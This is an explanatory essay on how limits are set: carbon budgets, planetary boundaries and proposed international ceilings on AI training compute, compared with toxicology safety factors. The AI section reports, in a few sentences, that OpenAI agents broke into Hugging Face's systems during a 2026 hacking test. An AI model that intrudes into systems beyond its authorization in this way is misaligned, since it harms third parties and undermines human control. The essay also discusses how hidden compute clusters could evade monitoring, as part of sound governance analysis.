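| 83% | 30 Gt | 430 Gt | 690 Gt |
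| 90% | 10 Gt | 370 Gt | 600 Gt |

A 90% chance of staying below 1.5°C would leave less than three months of current emissions.

The same budget can also sound cautious or risky depending on the description. A government that supports a world budget of about 690 Gt can accurately say that it gives an 83% chance of staying below 2°C, or that it gives a roughly even chance of exceeding 1.8°C. A temperature target therefore means little without a probability.

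Toxicologists would probably find a 50% chance too low, since they divide even the lower confidence limit of the benchmark dose by 100. The case for accepting 50% is that 1.5°C isn't a harm threshold. Exceeding it by a tenth of a degree does more damage than meeting it, but not enormously more, and governments can tighten their plans if the estimates get worse. That argument is weaker for 2°C, which the UN's expert dialogue described as a line to defend. The IPCC's scenario categories partly reflect this difference, since they use a chance of more than 50% for 1.5°C and more than 67% for 2°C.

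The percentages are also less reliable than they look, because they cover only the uncertainty in warming per tonne. Forster and colleagues estimate that human activity had warmed the world by 1.24°C on average over 2016–2025, with a range of 1.0 to 1.5°C. The same formula leaves about 670 Gt for 1.5°C at the low end of that range and nothing at the high end. When they include more of the uncertainties, some budgets for low temperature limits and high probabilities become negative, which means the world would exceed the limit even if emissions stopped today.

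### Why published budgets differ

The remaining budget is what is left after subtracting several uncertain numbers from a temperature limit that is now close. A change of 0.1°C in any of them moves the budget by

0.1 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 220 Gt

which is more than the whole remaining budget for 1.5°C, but only about a fifth of the budget for 2°C.

The largest revision came in 2018. In its previous assessment, the IPCC had given a budget of 400 Gt from 2011 for a 66% chance of staying below 1.5°C. The world emitted about 290 Gt over the next seven years, which should have left 110 Gt, but the IPCC's special report gave 420 Gt from the start of 2018.

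The old budget came from models that simulated somewhat more warming from past emissions than had occurred. The new method started from measured warming and used models only for future warming. This was an improvement, but it made the result depend heavily on how researchers measured past warming. Some temperature records combine air temperatures over land with water temperatures at the sea surface, and the water has warmed a little less than the air above it. When the IPCC used that combination instead of air temperatures everywhere, the 420 Gt budget rose to 570 Gt.

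Since 2021, revisions have mostly lowered the budget. The 1.5°C budget fell from 500 Gt at the start of 2020 to 130 Gt at the start of 2026, and emissions account for about 250 Gt of the difference. Most of the rest, about 100 Gt, comes from a new estimate of the effect of aerosols, tiny particles that cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Burning coal and oil produces many of them, so cutting emissions also removes some of this cooling. Forster and colleagues now expect that loss of cooling to cause more warming than the IPCC had assumed. The remaining reduction comes mainly from recent warming that was faster than expected.

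The budget also assumes cuts in other pollutants. In the median scenario, methane emissions fall by about half between 2020 and 2050, and nitrous oxide by about 20%. The budget could be about 200 Gt higher or lower, depending on how far these emissions fall. If farmers and gas companies don't cut methane, the world would have to emit less carbon dioxide to meet the same temperature target.

Small revisions can even leave the budget unchanged after a year of emissions. The world emitted about 42 Gt in 2025, but the 1.5°C budget from Forster's group stayed at 130 Gt. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) explains that estimated human-caused warming had risen less than expected, which largely offset the year's emissions. This is plausible because 42 Gt causes only about 0.02°C of warming.

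Revisions to the emissions record matter much less. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that the Global Carbon Project raised its estimates of past fossil emissions by about 0.3 Gt a year, or 1.5 Gt over five years, largely because cement reabsorbs less carbon dioxide than researchers had thought.

The uncertainty in the 1.5°C budget is now larger than the budget itself, so the exact number is a poor basis for planning. But very little is left, since most of the plausible budgets would run out within a couple of decades even if emissions stayed constant. The 2°C budget is more useful, because a revision of 100 or 200 Gt changes the schedule by only a few years.

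### Dividing the budget among countries

The formula gives one carbon budget for the whole world. Climate science can't determine how to divide it because, as Knutti and colleagues point out, deciding who has to do how much depends on values and on arguments about fairness.

In 2009 WBGU, the German advisory council behind the "tolerable window", proposed dividing a world budget of 750 Gt for 2010 to 2050 equally among everyone alive in 2010. It expected this budget to give a two-thirds chance of staying below 2°C. At the emission rates of the time, the United States would have used up its share in 6 years, Germany in 10 and China in 24. WBGU expected rich countries to buy unused shares from poorer ones.

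A country with high emissions might prefer to divide the budget in proportion to current emissions, on the grounds that it can't replace its power stations and vehicles overnight. These are rough shares of the Global Carbon Project's 1,035 Gt for 2°C under each rule:

| | Share of fossil emissions | Share of population | Budget by emissions | Budget by population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 32% | 17% | 330 Gt | 175 Gt |
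| United States | 13% | 4% | 135 Gt | 40 Gt |
| India | 8% | 18% | 85 Gt | 185 Gt |

By population, the United States would have about 8 years of its current fossil emissions left and India more than 50.

If each of these three countries chose the rule that gives it the larger share, each could defend its claim as fair, but together they would claim about 650 Gt. The total would be 550 Gt if all three used emissions and 400 Gt if all three used population.

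The starting date matters as much as the rule. Because warming depends on total emissions, there is a good argument for counting those of past generations too. If the count starts in 1850, the world's total budget for a 50% chance of 2°C is about 3,700 Gt, and 4% of that is about 150 Gt. The United States has already emitted more than 400 Gt from fossil fuels alone, so it would have exceeded that share by at least about 250 Gt. Its government could reply that nobody understood the damage for much of that time, but a large part of those emissions came after 1990, when the risk was well known.

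Equal shares per person ignore cold winters and what a country can afford, and someone has to decide whether later population growth counts. Still, shares based on current emissions seem harder to justify as a permanent rule, because they give the most to countries that have done the least to cut their emissions.

Even a country with an agreed share would need to count its emissions the same way as the scientists who calculated the budget, and at present governments don't. Extra carbon dioxide in the air makes forests grow faster, and many governments subtract the carbon dioxide this growth absorbs on land they manage from their reported emissions. The budget calculation already includes it as natural absorption, so subtracting it counts it twice. According to Forster and colleagues, the scientists' accounting makes land use a source of about 5 Gt a year over the past decade, while governments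 reported it as a sink of 3.8 Gt.

The gap of roughly 9 Gt is about a fifth of world emissions. If officials divided the 2°C budget by their own count of emissions, about 33 Gt a year instead of 42, the budget would appear to last 32 years instead of 25. Governments could also announce that the world had reached net zero while the planet was still warming.

### Who enforces it

No international body can stop the world from exceeding a carbon budget. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its emission limit was supposed to make up the excess, plus 30%, in the next period. Canada was far above its limit and announced in 2011 that it would leave the treaty, so it never had to make up its excess. Under the Paris Agreement, countries choose their own contributions, and the committee that oversees compliance cannot punish them.

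National governments can bind themselves by law, as Britain did with the Climate Change Act 2008, which requires the government to set legal caps on emissions for successive five-year periods. The act calls these caps carbon budgets, although they also cover other greenhouse gases, Parliament approves them one at a time, and they are not based on an agreed British share of a world total.

Courts have begun to use budgets as well. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court examined an estimate by the government's environmental advisers that Germany could emit 6.7 Gt from 2020. They based this on a 67% chance of keeping warming to 1.75°C and on Germany's share of world population. The emissions that German law allowed by 2030 would leave less than 1 Gt of this budget. The court considered the estimate too uncertain to justify striking down the law for exceeding it, but ordered parliament to specify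 the cuts after 2030 so that younger people would not bear nearly the whole burden. Parliament then moved the target date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland, partly because the country had not quantified its emission limits through a carbon budget or otherwise. The Swiss government had correctly argued that there was no established method for calculating a national budget, but the court did not accept this as a reason for having no quantified limit.

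## Planetary boundaries and the zone of uncertainty

Governments chose the 2°C target partly because they thought they could meet it. *Planetary Boundaries* (Rockström, Steffen and 27 colleagues, September 2009), published three months before the Copenhagen summit, proposed limits that took no account of political feasibility. The scientists asked how far people could push the planet before it might change abruptly. They identified nine processes that need a limit, from climate change to the loss of species, and proposed numerical limits for seven.

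They used the Holocene as their reference, the roughly 10,000 years since the last ice age, when farming and cities developed under fairly stable conditions. WBGU had used past temperatures in a similar way, and the group cites WBGU's tolerable window as a forerunner.

### Placing a boundary

To set a planetary boundary, scientists first choose a control variable, a measurable quantity that stands for the whole process, such as the concentration of carbon dioxide for climate change. They then estimate the range within which a dangerous change may begin, which they call the zone of uncertainty. Finally, they put the boundary at the lower, safer end of that zone.

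Rockström and colleagues distinguish a threshold, which is a property of nature, from a boundary, which people choose. How far to stay from a threshold depends on how much risk a society will accept and how well it could cope with the change. *A Safe Operating Space for Humanity*, the short version published in *Nature*, describes the group's choice as "conservative, risk-averse".

Toxicologists who use a benchmark dose also start from the lower end of a range, but they then divide it by about 100. A planetary boundary gets no further division, so if scientists have put the whole zone too high, no other margin makes up for the error.

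### The climate boundary

The boundary for carbon dioxide comes mainly from the distant past. The concentration fell over the last 65 million years, and the planet stayed largely free of ice until it reached about 450 parts per million (ppm), give or take 100. Going back up through that range could therefore melt some of the great ice sheets:

boundary: 450 − 100 = 350 ppm

top of the zone: 450 + 100 = 550 ppm

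Atmospheric carbon dioxide passed 350 ppm in the late 1980s and was about 387 ppm in 2009, so meeting the 350 ppm boundary would require lowering the concentration.

Rockström and colleagues also argued that climate models left out slow changes. Ice sheets, for example, reflect sunlight, so the planet absorbs more heat as they shrink. The models gave about 3°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, but including slow changes raised this to about 6°C. From a pre-industrial level of 280 ppm, the eventual warming is

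at 350 ppm: log₂(350 ÷ 280) × 3 ≈ 1.0°C, or 1.9°C with slow changes

at 450 ppm: log₂(450 ÷ 280) × 3 ≈ 2.1°C, or 4.1°C with slow changes

On these figures, warming stays below 2°C even in the very long run at 350 ppm, but not at 450 ppm, the level the IPCC had equated with 2°C. However, the slow changes take centuries or longer, so the case for 350 ppm depends partly on how far ahead one looks.

The group set a second climate boundary of 1 watt per square metre for the extra heating that people cause, with a zone of uncertainty up to 1.5. The best estimate of this heating in 2009 was 1.6, but the plausible range was 0.6 to 2.4, so by this measure nobody could be sure that the world had crossed the boundary.

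### When the threshold is known

Even a well-understood threshold doesn't determine the boundary. Carbon dioxide makes seawater more acidic and removes the carbonate that corals and many shellfish need. Chemists measure this with the saturation of aragonite, a mineral in these animals' shells and skeletons. Below a saturation of 1, aragonite starts to dissolve.

Many animals suffer well before that, so Rockström and colleagues set the boundary at 80% of the pre-industrial average:

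0.8 × 3.44 ≈ 2.75

The actual average was about 2.9. They chose 80%, which they called a subjective value, to keep polar waters above 1 and most corals in adequate conditions.

### When no global threshold is known

For several processes, including biodiversity loss, scientists know of no global threshold. Fossils suggest that between 0.1 and 1 in every million species normally died out each year. Rockström and colleagues set the boundary at 10 per million per year, with a zone of uncertainty from 10 to 100, and estimated the actual rate at 100 or more.

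They had not observed ecosystems failing at either end of that zone. They wrote that scientists could not yet measure the role species play in keeping ecosystems working, so they offered the extinction rate as a stand-in. It is a crude measure because losing a top predator or a reef-building coral does far more damage than losing most other species. The boundary of 10 is therefore a judgement that a rate about ten times the natural one is tolerable.

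Legal Planet's *How useful are “planetary boundaries”?* (2009), a post on an environmental law blog, called the number for the extinction boundary "a complete shot in the dark" and criticized the group for then presenting it as a firm limit. The criticism is fair, but it matters less for the conclusion that extinctions were too frequent, because they would also have exceeded a boundary several times higher.

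The phosphorus boundary was set on a different judgement. Fertiliser that washes into the sea could eventually deprive much of the deep ocean of oxygen. Modelling suggests that an inflow only 20% above the natural rate could have triggered such events in the past, yet Rockström and colleagues set the boundary at ten times the natural rate, slightly above the inflow when they wrote. They did so because phosphorus builds up over roughly 10,000 years. In their simulation, a tenfold inflow lasting 1,000 years raised the oxygen-free share of the ocean from 14% to 22%.

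This boundary is far above the modelled trigger, so it is not at the cautious end of the physical range. It is safe only if we consider just the next thousand years or so. The group uses the term "ethical time horizon" for the period that should count.

### Why the nitrogen boundary rose

Factories and crops such as soya convert nitrogen from the air into forms that plants can use. Much of this nitrogen then washes into lakes and coastal waters, where it feeds algae that use up the oxygen. In 2009 Rockström and colleagues proposed limiting this conversion to 35 million tonnes a year, about a quarter of the amount at the time, and called the figure a first guess.

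*Planetary boundaries* (Steffen, Richardson and colleagues, 2015) raised the limit to 62 million tonnes, with a zone of uncertainty from 62 to 82 million. It relied on work by Wim de Vries and colleagues, who had calculated a separate limit for each of four harms: ammonia in the air, warming from nitrous oxide, nitrate in drinking water, and excess algae. Those limits ranged from 20 million tonnes to more than 130 million.

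Limiting warming from nitrous oxide would cap human nitrogen fixation at 20 million tonnes of nitrogen a year. Steffen and colleagues set this limit aside because the climate boundary already covered warming, and instead used the limit for preventing excess algal growth in water. That limit ranged from 62 to 82 million tonnes a year, depending on how much nitrogen water is assumed to tolerate, and they chose 62.

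A toxicologist would normally start from the harm that appears at the lowest dose, which here would give 20. Leaving that harm to the climate boundary avoids counting it twice, but this only works if governments respect the climate boundary, which the world had already crossed. The choice of harm changed the number much more than the choice of a point within the zone did.

Steffen and colleagues also compared the new boundary with the amount needed to grow enough food. De Vries and colleagues had estimated that nine billion people would need 50 to 80 million tonnes a year, depending on how efficiently farmers used it, while another study estimated 95 million. The boundary is therefore feasible only with considerable changes in farming and perhaps in diets.

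The calculation also reduced nitrogen use where waters were overloaded without allowing more where soils were poor. Steffen and colleagues acknowledged that a better distribution of nitrogen might raise the boundary to about 132 million tonnes. Actual use was about 150 million tonnes, so the world would have exceeded even that boundary.

### From three crossed boundaries to seven

The number of crossed boundaries is the framework's best-known result:

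| Assessment | Boundaries crossed | Added since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3 | Climate change, biodiversity loss, nitrogen |
| 2015 | 4 | Land use |
| 2023 | 6 | Freshwater, synthetic substances |
| 2025 | 7 | Ocean acidification |
| 2026 | 7 | None |

Some of the increase in the table comes from new measures, so the table is not simply a record of how fast the planet is deteriorating. In 2009 the land boundary allowed crops on 15% of ice-free land, and they covered about 12%, so land use was within the boundary. In 2015 Steffen and colleagues measured forests instead. They set the boundary at 75% of the original forest remaining and estimated that 62% remained, which put land use outside it.

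They had good reasons to change the measure. For example, clearing too much of the Amazon could reduce rainfall until much of the remaining forest turns into savanna. But they described their figures for temperate and northern forests as provisional. The new result also didn't mean the world had cleared a fifth of its land in six years.

In 2023 scientists assessed all nine boundaries for the first time, according to Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Planetary boundaries* (2023). The freshwater boundary had previously limited total consumption, and the world was well within it. The new version limits the share of land with unusually high or low river flow or soil moisture, and the world had crossed it. Scientists also set the first numerical boundary for synthetic substances, at zero for chemicals released without adequate safety testing. This is stricter than the approach of food regulators,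 who allow small default intakes of untested chemicals.

The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research has published a yearly update on the planetary boundaries since 2024. Ocean acidification became the seventh boundary crossed in 2025, and the Planetary Health Check (2026) again found seven crossed. Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* reports that all seven are getting worse, which is better evidence of deterioration than the rising count. Four are in the high-risk zone, beyond the zone of uncertainty: climate change, damage to the living world, nitrogen and phosphorus, and synthetic substances.

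Climate change is in the high-risk zone on only one of its two measures. Globaia's *A Living Planet* (2026), a companion site to the assessment, puts the extra heating at 3.1 watts per square metre, about twice the original upper limit of the zone of uncertainty. It puts carbon dioxide at 426 ppm, which is still within the zone of uncertainty. The upper limit for carbon dioxide has come down from 550 to 450 ppm, the figure that Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries breached as oceans cross dangerous threshold* gives for 2025.

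The boundary stayed at 350 ppm, but the narrower zone makes the same concentration look much more dangerous. Suppose that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the zone. The chance that 426 ppm is already past it is

with the 2009 zone: (426 − 350) ÷ (550 − 350) = 38%

with the narrower zone: (426 − 350) ÷ (450 − 350) = 76%

The framework gives no such probabilities. NDTV's *Earth Has Breached 7 Of 9 Planetary Boundaries, Scientists Warn* explains that crossing a boundary raises the risk of large and perhaps irreversible change but does not mean immediate catastrophe.

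### The dispute over tipping points

In 2012 the Breakthrough Institute, an American environmental research group, argued that six of the nine processes have no global tipping point, including land use, biodiversity loss, nitrogen and freshwater. Their effects are mostly local, and using more nitrogen or land can benefit people as well as harm them. The institute therefore considered a global maximum for such a process arbitrary. In 2018 José Montoya and colleagues likewise found no evidence of a global tipping point for biodiversity, and thought the idea of one could lead to bad policy.

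Rockström and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that every process has a tipping point, and that a boundary marks rising risk. The 2009 paper supports them, since it separates processes with sharp global thresholds from those without and lists a global threshold for land use as unlikely. It also argues that local damage in enough places adds up to a global problem, and that losing forests or species can make a threshold elsewhere easier to cross.

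This answers the charge that the framework's proponents misread the science, but it leaves them with a weaker claim. The same paper describes the boundaries as "non-negotiable planetary preconditions" and stresses that thresholds exist regardless of people's preferences. That language suits an ice sheet's threshold but not an extinction rate of 10 per million, which is a judgement about acceptable decline, much like ICRP's choice of 20 mSv a year. Montoya and colleagues similarly asked in their answer why a limit that is neither planetary nor clearly defined should be called a planetary boundary.

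### Using up the safe space

William Schlesinger, who studies the chemistry of ecosystems, warned in 2009 that managing by thresholds lets slow, diffuse damage continue until it is too late. The original paper gives him some support. It sets the limit for cropland at 15% and calls the remaining 3% an "allowed" expansion of about 400 million hectares, an area larger than India.

Placing boundaries at the low end of the zone answers part of this objection. A country that uses everything up to the boundary should still be short of the threshold, if there is one. But where damage grows steadily, every hectare used below the boundary also does harm. Radiation regulators addressed this problem by adding ALARA to the dose limit, but the planetary boundaries framework has no equivalent duty. Rockström and colleagues did not directly address either point in 2009, but they wrote that their framework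 was not a roadmap for development and that societies would have to choose their own path within it.

### Who draws the zone

The boundary's position depends on who estimates the zone, even though the placement rule sounds objective. Suppose nine experts think danger could begin at 380 ppm or higher, and a tenth thinks it could begin at 320. If the zone has to include everyone's view, the boundary is 320 ppm with the tenth expert on the panel and 380 ppm without.

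The climate zone of uncertainty relied heavily on a single 2008 study by James Hansen and colleagues, which supplied both the range of 350 to 550 ppm of CO2 and the estimate that doubling CO2 would cause 6°C of warming. Hansen also co-wrote the boundaries paper, which had 29 authors. Another group might well have chosen a different range, though that doesn't make this one wrong.

Rockström and colleagues called their boundaries rough first estimates, acknowledged a debate about where the climate boundary should be, and rated several others as highly uncertain. Later revisions show that they were willing to change the numbers. Still, the lower end of a zone of uncertainty lacks what a carbon budget has, which is a stated chance of keeping warming below a given limit that lets a government see how cautious the budget is.

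Each of the 2009 boundaries was also set on the assumption that none of the others had been crossed, although the same paper counted three that had. Crossing one boundary can shrink the safe range for another. A damaged forest, for example, absorbs less carbon dioxide, which leaves less room for emissions. With seven boundaries now crossed, a limit that would be cautious if the others were intact may no longer be cautious enough.

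## How proposed ceilings on training compute have been set

Scientists who set planetary boundaries could estimate a range in which dangerous change might begin. Nobody has a comparable range for training compute, but treaty drafters still have to choose a number. Published proposals set the ceiling between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

### Why regulate compute at all?

MIRI's main reason for limiting compute is that developers can estimate it before training. MIRI also lists other advantages, adapted from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025). A developer who knows the total in advance is unlikely to cross a compute limit by accident, but could easily cross a capability limit that way. Outsiders can check the total by monitoring the chips. Compute also roughly tracks capability and cost.

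Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that tests for dangerous abilities also miss kinds of failure that nobody has foreseen.

Hardware is also easier to control than software, which anyone can copy. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and that only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them.

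These are good reasons to count operations, but they don't help in deciding how many to allow.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published its draft in November 2025, in a report by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It uses three levels:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| New training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
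| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| New training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs advance approval and monitoring |
| New training below 10^22 FLOP | Free |

In the middle band, a developer would have to submit its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to agree in writing before training began. The treaty body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Another version, *Article IV* from If Anyone Builds It, has the same numerical limits but a weaker check, because a run may go ahead if the authority neither replies nor asks for more time within 30 days.

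People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these, so governments can't withdraw them. The 10^23 limit is meant to stop people from making large changes to them.

Scher and colleagues don't derive the proposed limit of 10^23 FLOP, and it would have prohibited at least one well-known improvement, the further training that turned DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, into DeepSeek-R1. They estimate that V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and R1 about 4 × 10^24 in total. These figures are rounded, but they suggest that the further training used several times the limit.

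### The reasons for 10^24

Because MIRI doesn't know how much training compute makes a model dangerous, it set its ceiling below the compute used to train existing models that seemed safe enough. It compared the ceiling with DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Both were close to the best models of mid-2025, and the ceiling is a third to a fifth of their training compute.

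MIRI set its proposed ceiling below the compute used to train these models for two reasons. First, the best models might already be close to having dangerous abilities, since some companies had said they could no longer rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Second, MIRI expected the agreement to take one or two years to enter into force, by which time better methods would produce more capable models with the same compute.

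Both are reasons for a margin, but they would justify a ceiling of 3 × 10^23 or 2 × 10^24 about as well. MIRI calls its numbers a best guess and says it isn't committed to them. In an emergency, the draft lets the head of the treaty's technical body change them immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China must both approve the change.

If the agreement really froze methods and data, the ceiling could arguably be much higher. The largest run with a published estimate used about 500 times as much compute as the ceiling allows, and the resulting model caused no catastrophe. With methods and data frozen, a new model trained with a tenth of that run's compute should be no more dangerous. But MIRI wants a ceiling that still holds if some researchers secretly find better methods, and it admits that even 10^24 is a gamble.

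Scher and colleagues also point to arms treaties that set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the great powers to scrap dozens of warships. The AI draft is less strict in this respect, because it allows existing models to remain in use.

The low ceiling could restrict many companies that have no interest in superintelligence. MIRI estimates that a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, which many such companies could afford. The draft allows exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars, and MIRI concedes that too low a ceiling would sacrifice a great deal of value.

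### Ordinary users and hidden computers

MIRI chose 10^22 FLOP as the monitoring level partly to leave hobbyists alone. Few people would reach it by accident, because doing so would take about a week on sixteen H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Checking compliance is harder, and favours a higher ceiling. MIRI's figure of 730 days for sixteen H100s to perform 10^24 operations gives the time a larger cluster would need, if it worked just as efficiently. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how visible each size of cluster would be if nobody tried to hide it:

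| H100s or equivalent | Visibility | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Mostly detectable by satellite | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal | 3 hours | 4 months |

A cluster in a shipping container could therefore exceed a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP within four months, but exceeding 10^27 FLOP in that time would take a very large data centre. The detection limits are uncertain because, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, the satellite result comes from a single public analysis, intelligence agencies may do better, and a determined government might hide even 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

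MIRI knew that large runs are easier to notice but chose to give that fact little weight. Its draft instead requires every cluster of more than sixteen H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. This would solve the problem of detecting smaller runs if inspectors could find every cluster, but MIRI says that a cluster of sixteen chips probably can't be monitored reliably.

### Other proposed ceilings

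Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, had proposed the same ceiling two years earlier. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. The lower threshold is a tenth of MIRI's, and sixteen H100s would exceed it in less than 18 hours. Countries would review the ceiling at least once a year.

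A companion paper, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), describes 10^24 FLOP as roughly the compute used to train ChatGPT. It gives several reasons for the number. A 1998 extrapolation predicted that computers would match the human brain in the 2020s, GPT-4 already scored better than most people on law exams, and some leaders of AI companies expected human-level AI within a few years. Most AI development also needed far less than 10^24 FLOP.

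The last reason does bear on the number, because it means the ban would affect few developers. The others are reasons to act soon, but they would support 10^23 or 10^25 just as well. GPT-4 had in fact used about twenty times the proposed ceiling, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models. (The paper also says that a ceiling set "too low" could let someone build human-level AI, apparently meaning too lenient.)

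By 2025 Miotti had moved to a much higher ceiling. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path*, a plan he wrote with several others, sets a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP and requires licensing from 10^25. Since the old ceiling would have banned the best models of its time and the new one would permit every model with a published compute estimate, the change may owe more to what governments might accept than to new evidence about danger.

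The physicist Anthony Aguirre also proposes a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP on training, in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, and a limit of 10^20 FLOP per second on running a model. He intends these limits as a hard stop against runaway superintelligence. He concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent less extreme but still disruptive AI unless it is quite low, so he relies on licences and strict legal liability for that. MIRI wants to stop earlier, before an AI can automate AI research, so the thousandfold gap between the two ceilings comes partly from disagreement about which harm to prevent.

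The proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | Ceiling (FLOP) | Main stated reason | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^24 | Human-level AI may be near, and most developers need less | Rough size of ChatGPT |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Nobody knows the dangerous level | Slightly below near-frontier models of mid-2025 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | Tests miss unforeseen dangers | A figure common in regulatory proposals |
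| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 | A hard stop against superintelligence | An adjustable starting value |

None of these numbers was calculated from an acceptable level of risk, as a limit based on a one-in-a-million risk of cancer is. They are all powers of ten, which avoids suggesting that they are precise.

The proposals also differ in what they count. Miotti's treaty defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do most training with numbers of fewer bits, so a literal reading would leave most training compute uncounted. Aguirre's longer essay, *Keep the Future Human* (2023), also counts the compute used to train earlier models that a new model learns from. If a developer uses 10^24 FLOP to train a small model on the outputs of a large one that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the small model counts as 5.01 × 10^26 FLOP, about 500 times the compute used in its own training.

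### Trigger levels in law

No government has adopted a ceiling. The compute levels in existing laws are triggers, which *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes as a way to identify the models that deserve regulators' attention.

European Union law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk" and gives its developer additional duties. State laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order also used 10^26 FLOP as a reporting threshold, but *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the order is no longer in force.

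A company that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP has extra duties in Europe, but under MIRI's draft agreement it would have used twenty times the permitted compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a ceiling equal to the European threshold for those duties. Using a familiar figure may make agreement easier, but a level chosen for closer scrutiny isn't necessarily a good level for a ban.

Existing laws also rely on developers to report their own compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no independent technical check of those reports in any of the jurisdictions it examined. An international ceiling would need such a check, because rival governments would hardly trust each other's figures.

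### The largest known runs, and what has happened since

As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for a training run was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half the ceiling of 10^27 that Aguirre proposes. The estimated run would take sixteen H100s 1,000 years. Developers have not disclosed the training compute of the closed frontier models they released in 2026, so outsiders cannot say with confidence whether any of them has passed 10^27.

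MIRI's proposed ceiling is 500 times lower than the compute used in the largest training run, but only three to five times lower than the compute used for the efficient models MIRI gave as examples. The smaller margin is probably the better guide, since those models performed close to the frontier with about a hundredth of the compute.

In its late 2025 draft, MIRI wrote that frontier models "aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense". It was referring mainly to the danger from superintelligence, which nobody has built since. But in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. In September OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capabilities, the top level of its safety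 framework. It also announced a system that could, under human direction, carry out research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, before these events, kept all three numbers. The events are a bigger problem for a ceiling of 10^27 than for one of 10^24, because the higher ceiling may permit models like these. But a regulator couldn't use the events to calculate a better number without knowing how much compute was used to train the models.

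## Which limit-setting practices carry over to compute ceilings

Treaty drafters chose their compute ceilings largely by judgement. Regulators in older fields also had little evidence, but they developed methods with steps that others can check. Testing those methods on compute is easiest if training techniques and data stay fixed, so that a developer always gets about the same capability from the same number of FLOP.

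### Dividing the largest run by 100

A toxicologist would look for the largest training run that did no harm and divide its compute by 100. None of the proposals described above does this, so the calculation is only an illustration. For the largest run with a published estimate, it gives

5 × 10^26 ÷ (10 × 10) = 5 × 10^24 FLOP

MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 is lower still and amounts to dividing by 500.

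In toxicology, the first safety factor of ten covers differences between animals and people. For AI, it might cover differences between tests and real use, since a model that seems harmless to its testers may do harm once millions of people have it. The second factor of ten, which toxicologists use for differences among people, would cover differences among developers.

The efficient models of 2025 came close to the frontier with about a hundredth of the largest run's compute, which suggests that differences among developers can use up the whole factor of 100. One of these models, gpt-oss-120B, took about as much compute as the calculated limit.

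MIRI's remaining factor of 5 could then cover the delay before a treaty takes effect. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, so a delay of one to two years would require a factor of 3 to 9. A factor of 5 is within that range, but MIRI didn't calculate its ceiling this way, and this reading leaves nothing to cover the difference between tests and real use.

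Dividing a dose by 10 also makes sense only if it reduces the danger by a useful amount. Nobody knows how much less dangerous a model would be if it were trained with a tenth of the compute.

### Has any large run done no harm?

The calculation also needs a training run that counts as a no-observed-adverse-effect level. If only a catastrophe counts as harm, every run so far qualifies. If breaking into another company's computers also counts, some runs don't, because OpenAI's agents did that to Hugging Face in July 2026. A toxicologist wouldn't accept a dose as harmless if a lower dose had done damage, so the largest published run would then qualify only if it used less compute than the models behind those agents. Outsiders don't know how much compute those models took.

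Suppose regulators decided that the published run already showed some harm. Toxicologists would then divide by a further 3 to 10, as the panel did for carbon tetrachloride:

5 × 10^26 ÷ (3 × 100) ≈ 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP

5 × 10^26 ÷ (10 × 100) = 5 × 10^23 FLOP

The ceiling could therefore be from 5 × 10^23 to 5 × 10^24, depending on what regulators count as harm and how seriously they take it. MIRI's number falls within that range, but this only weakly supports it, because the range is based on factors taken from experiments on rats.

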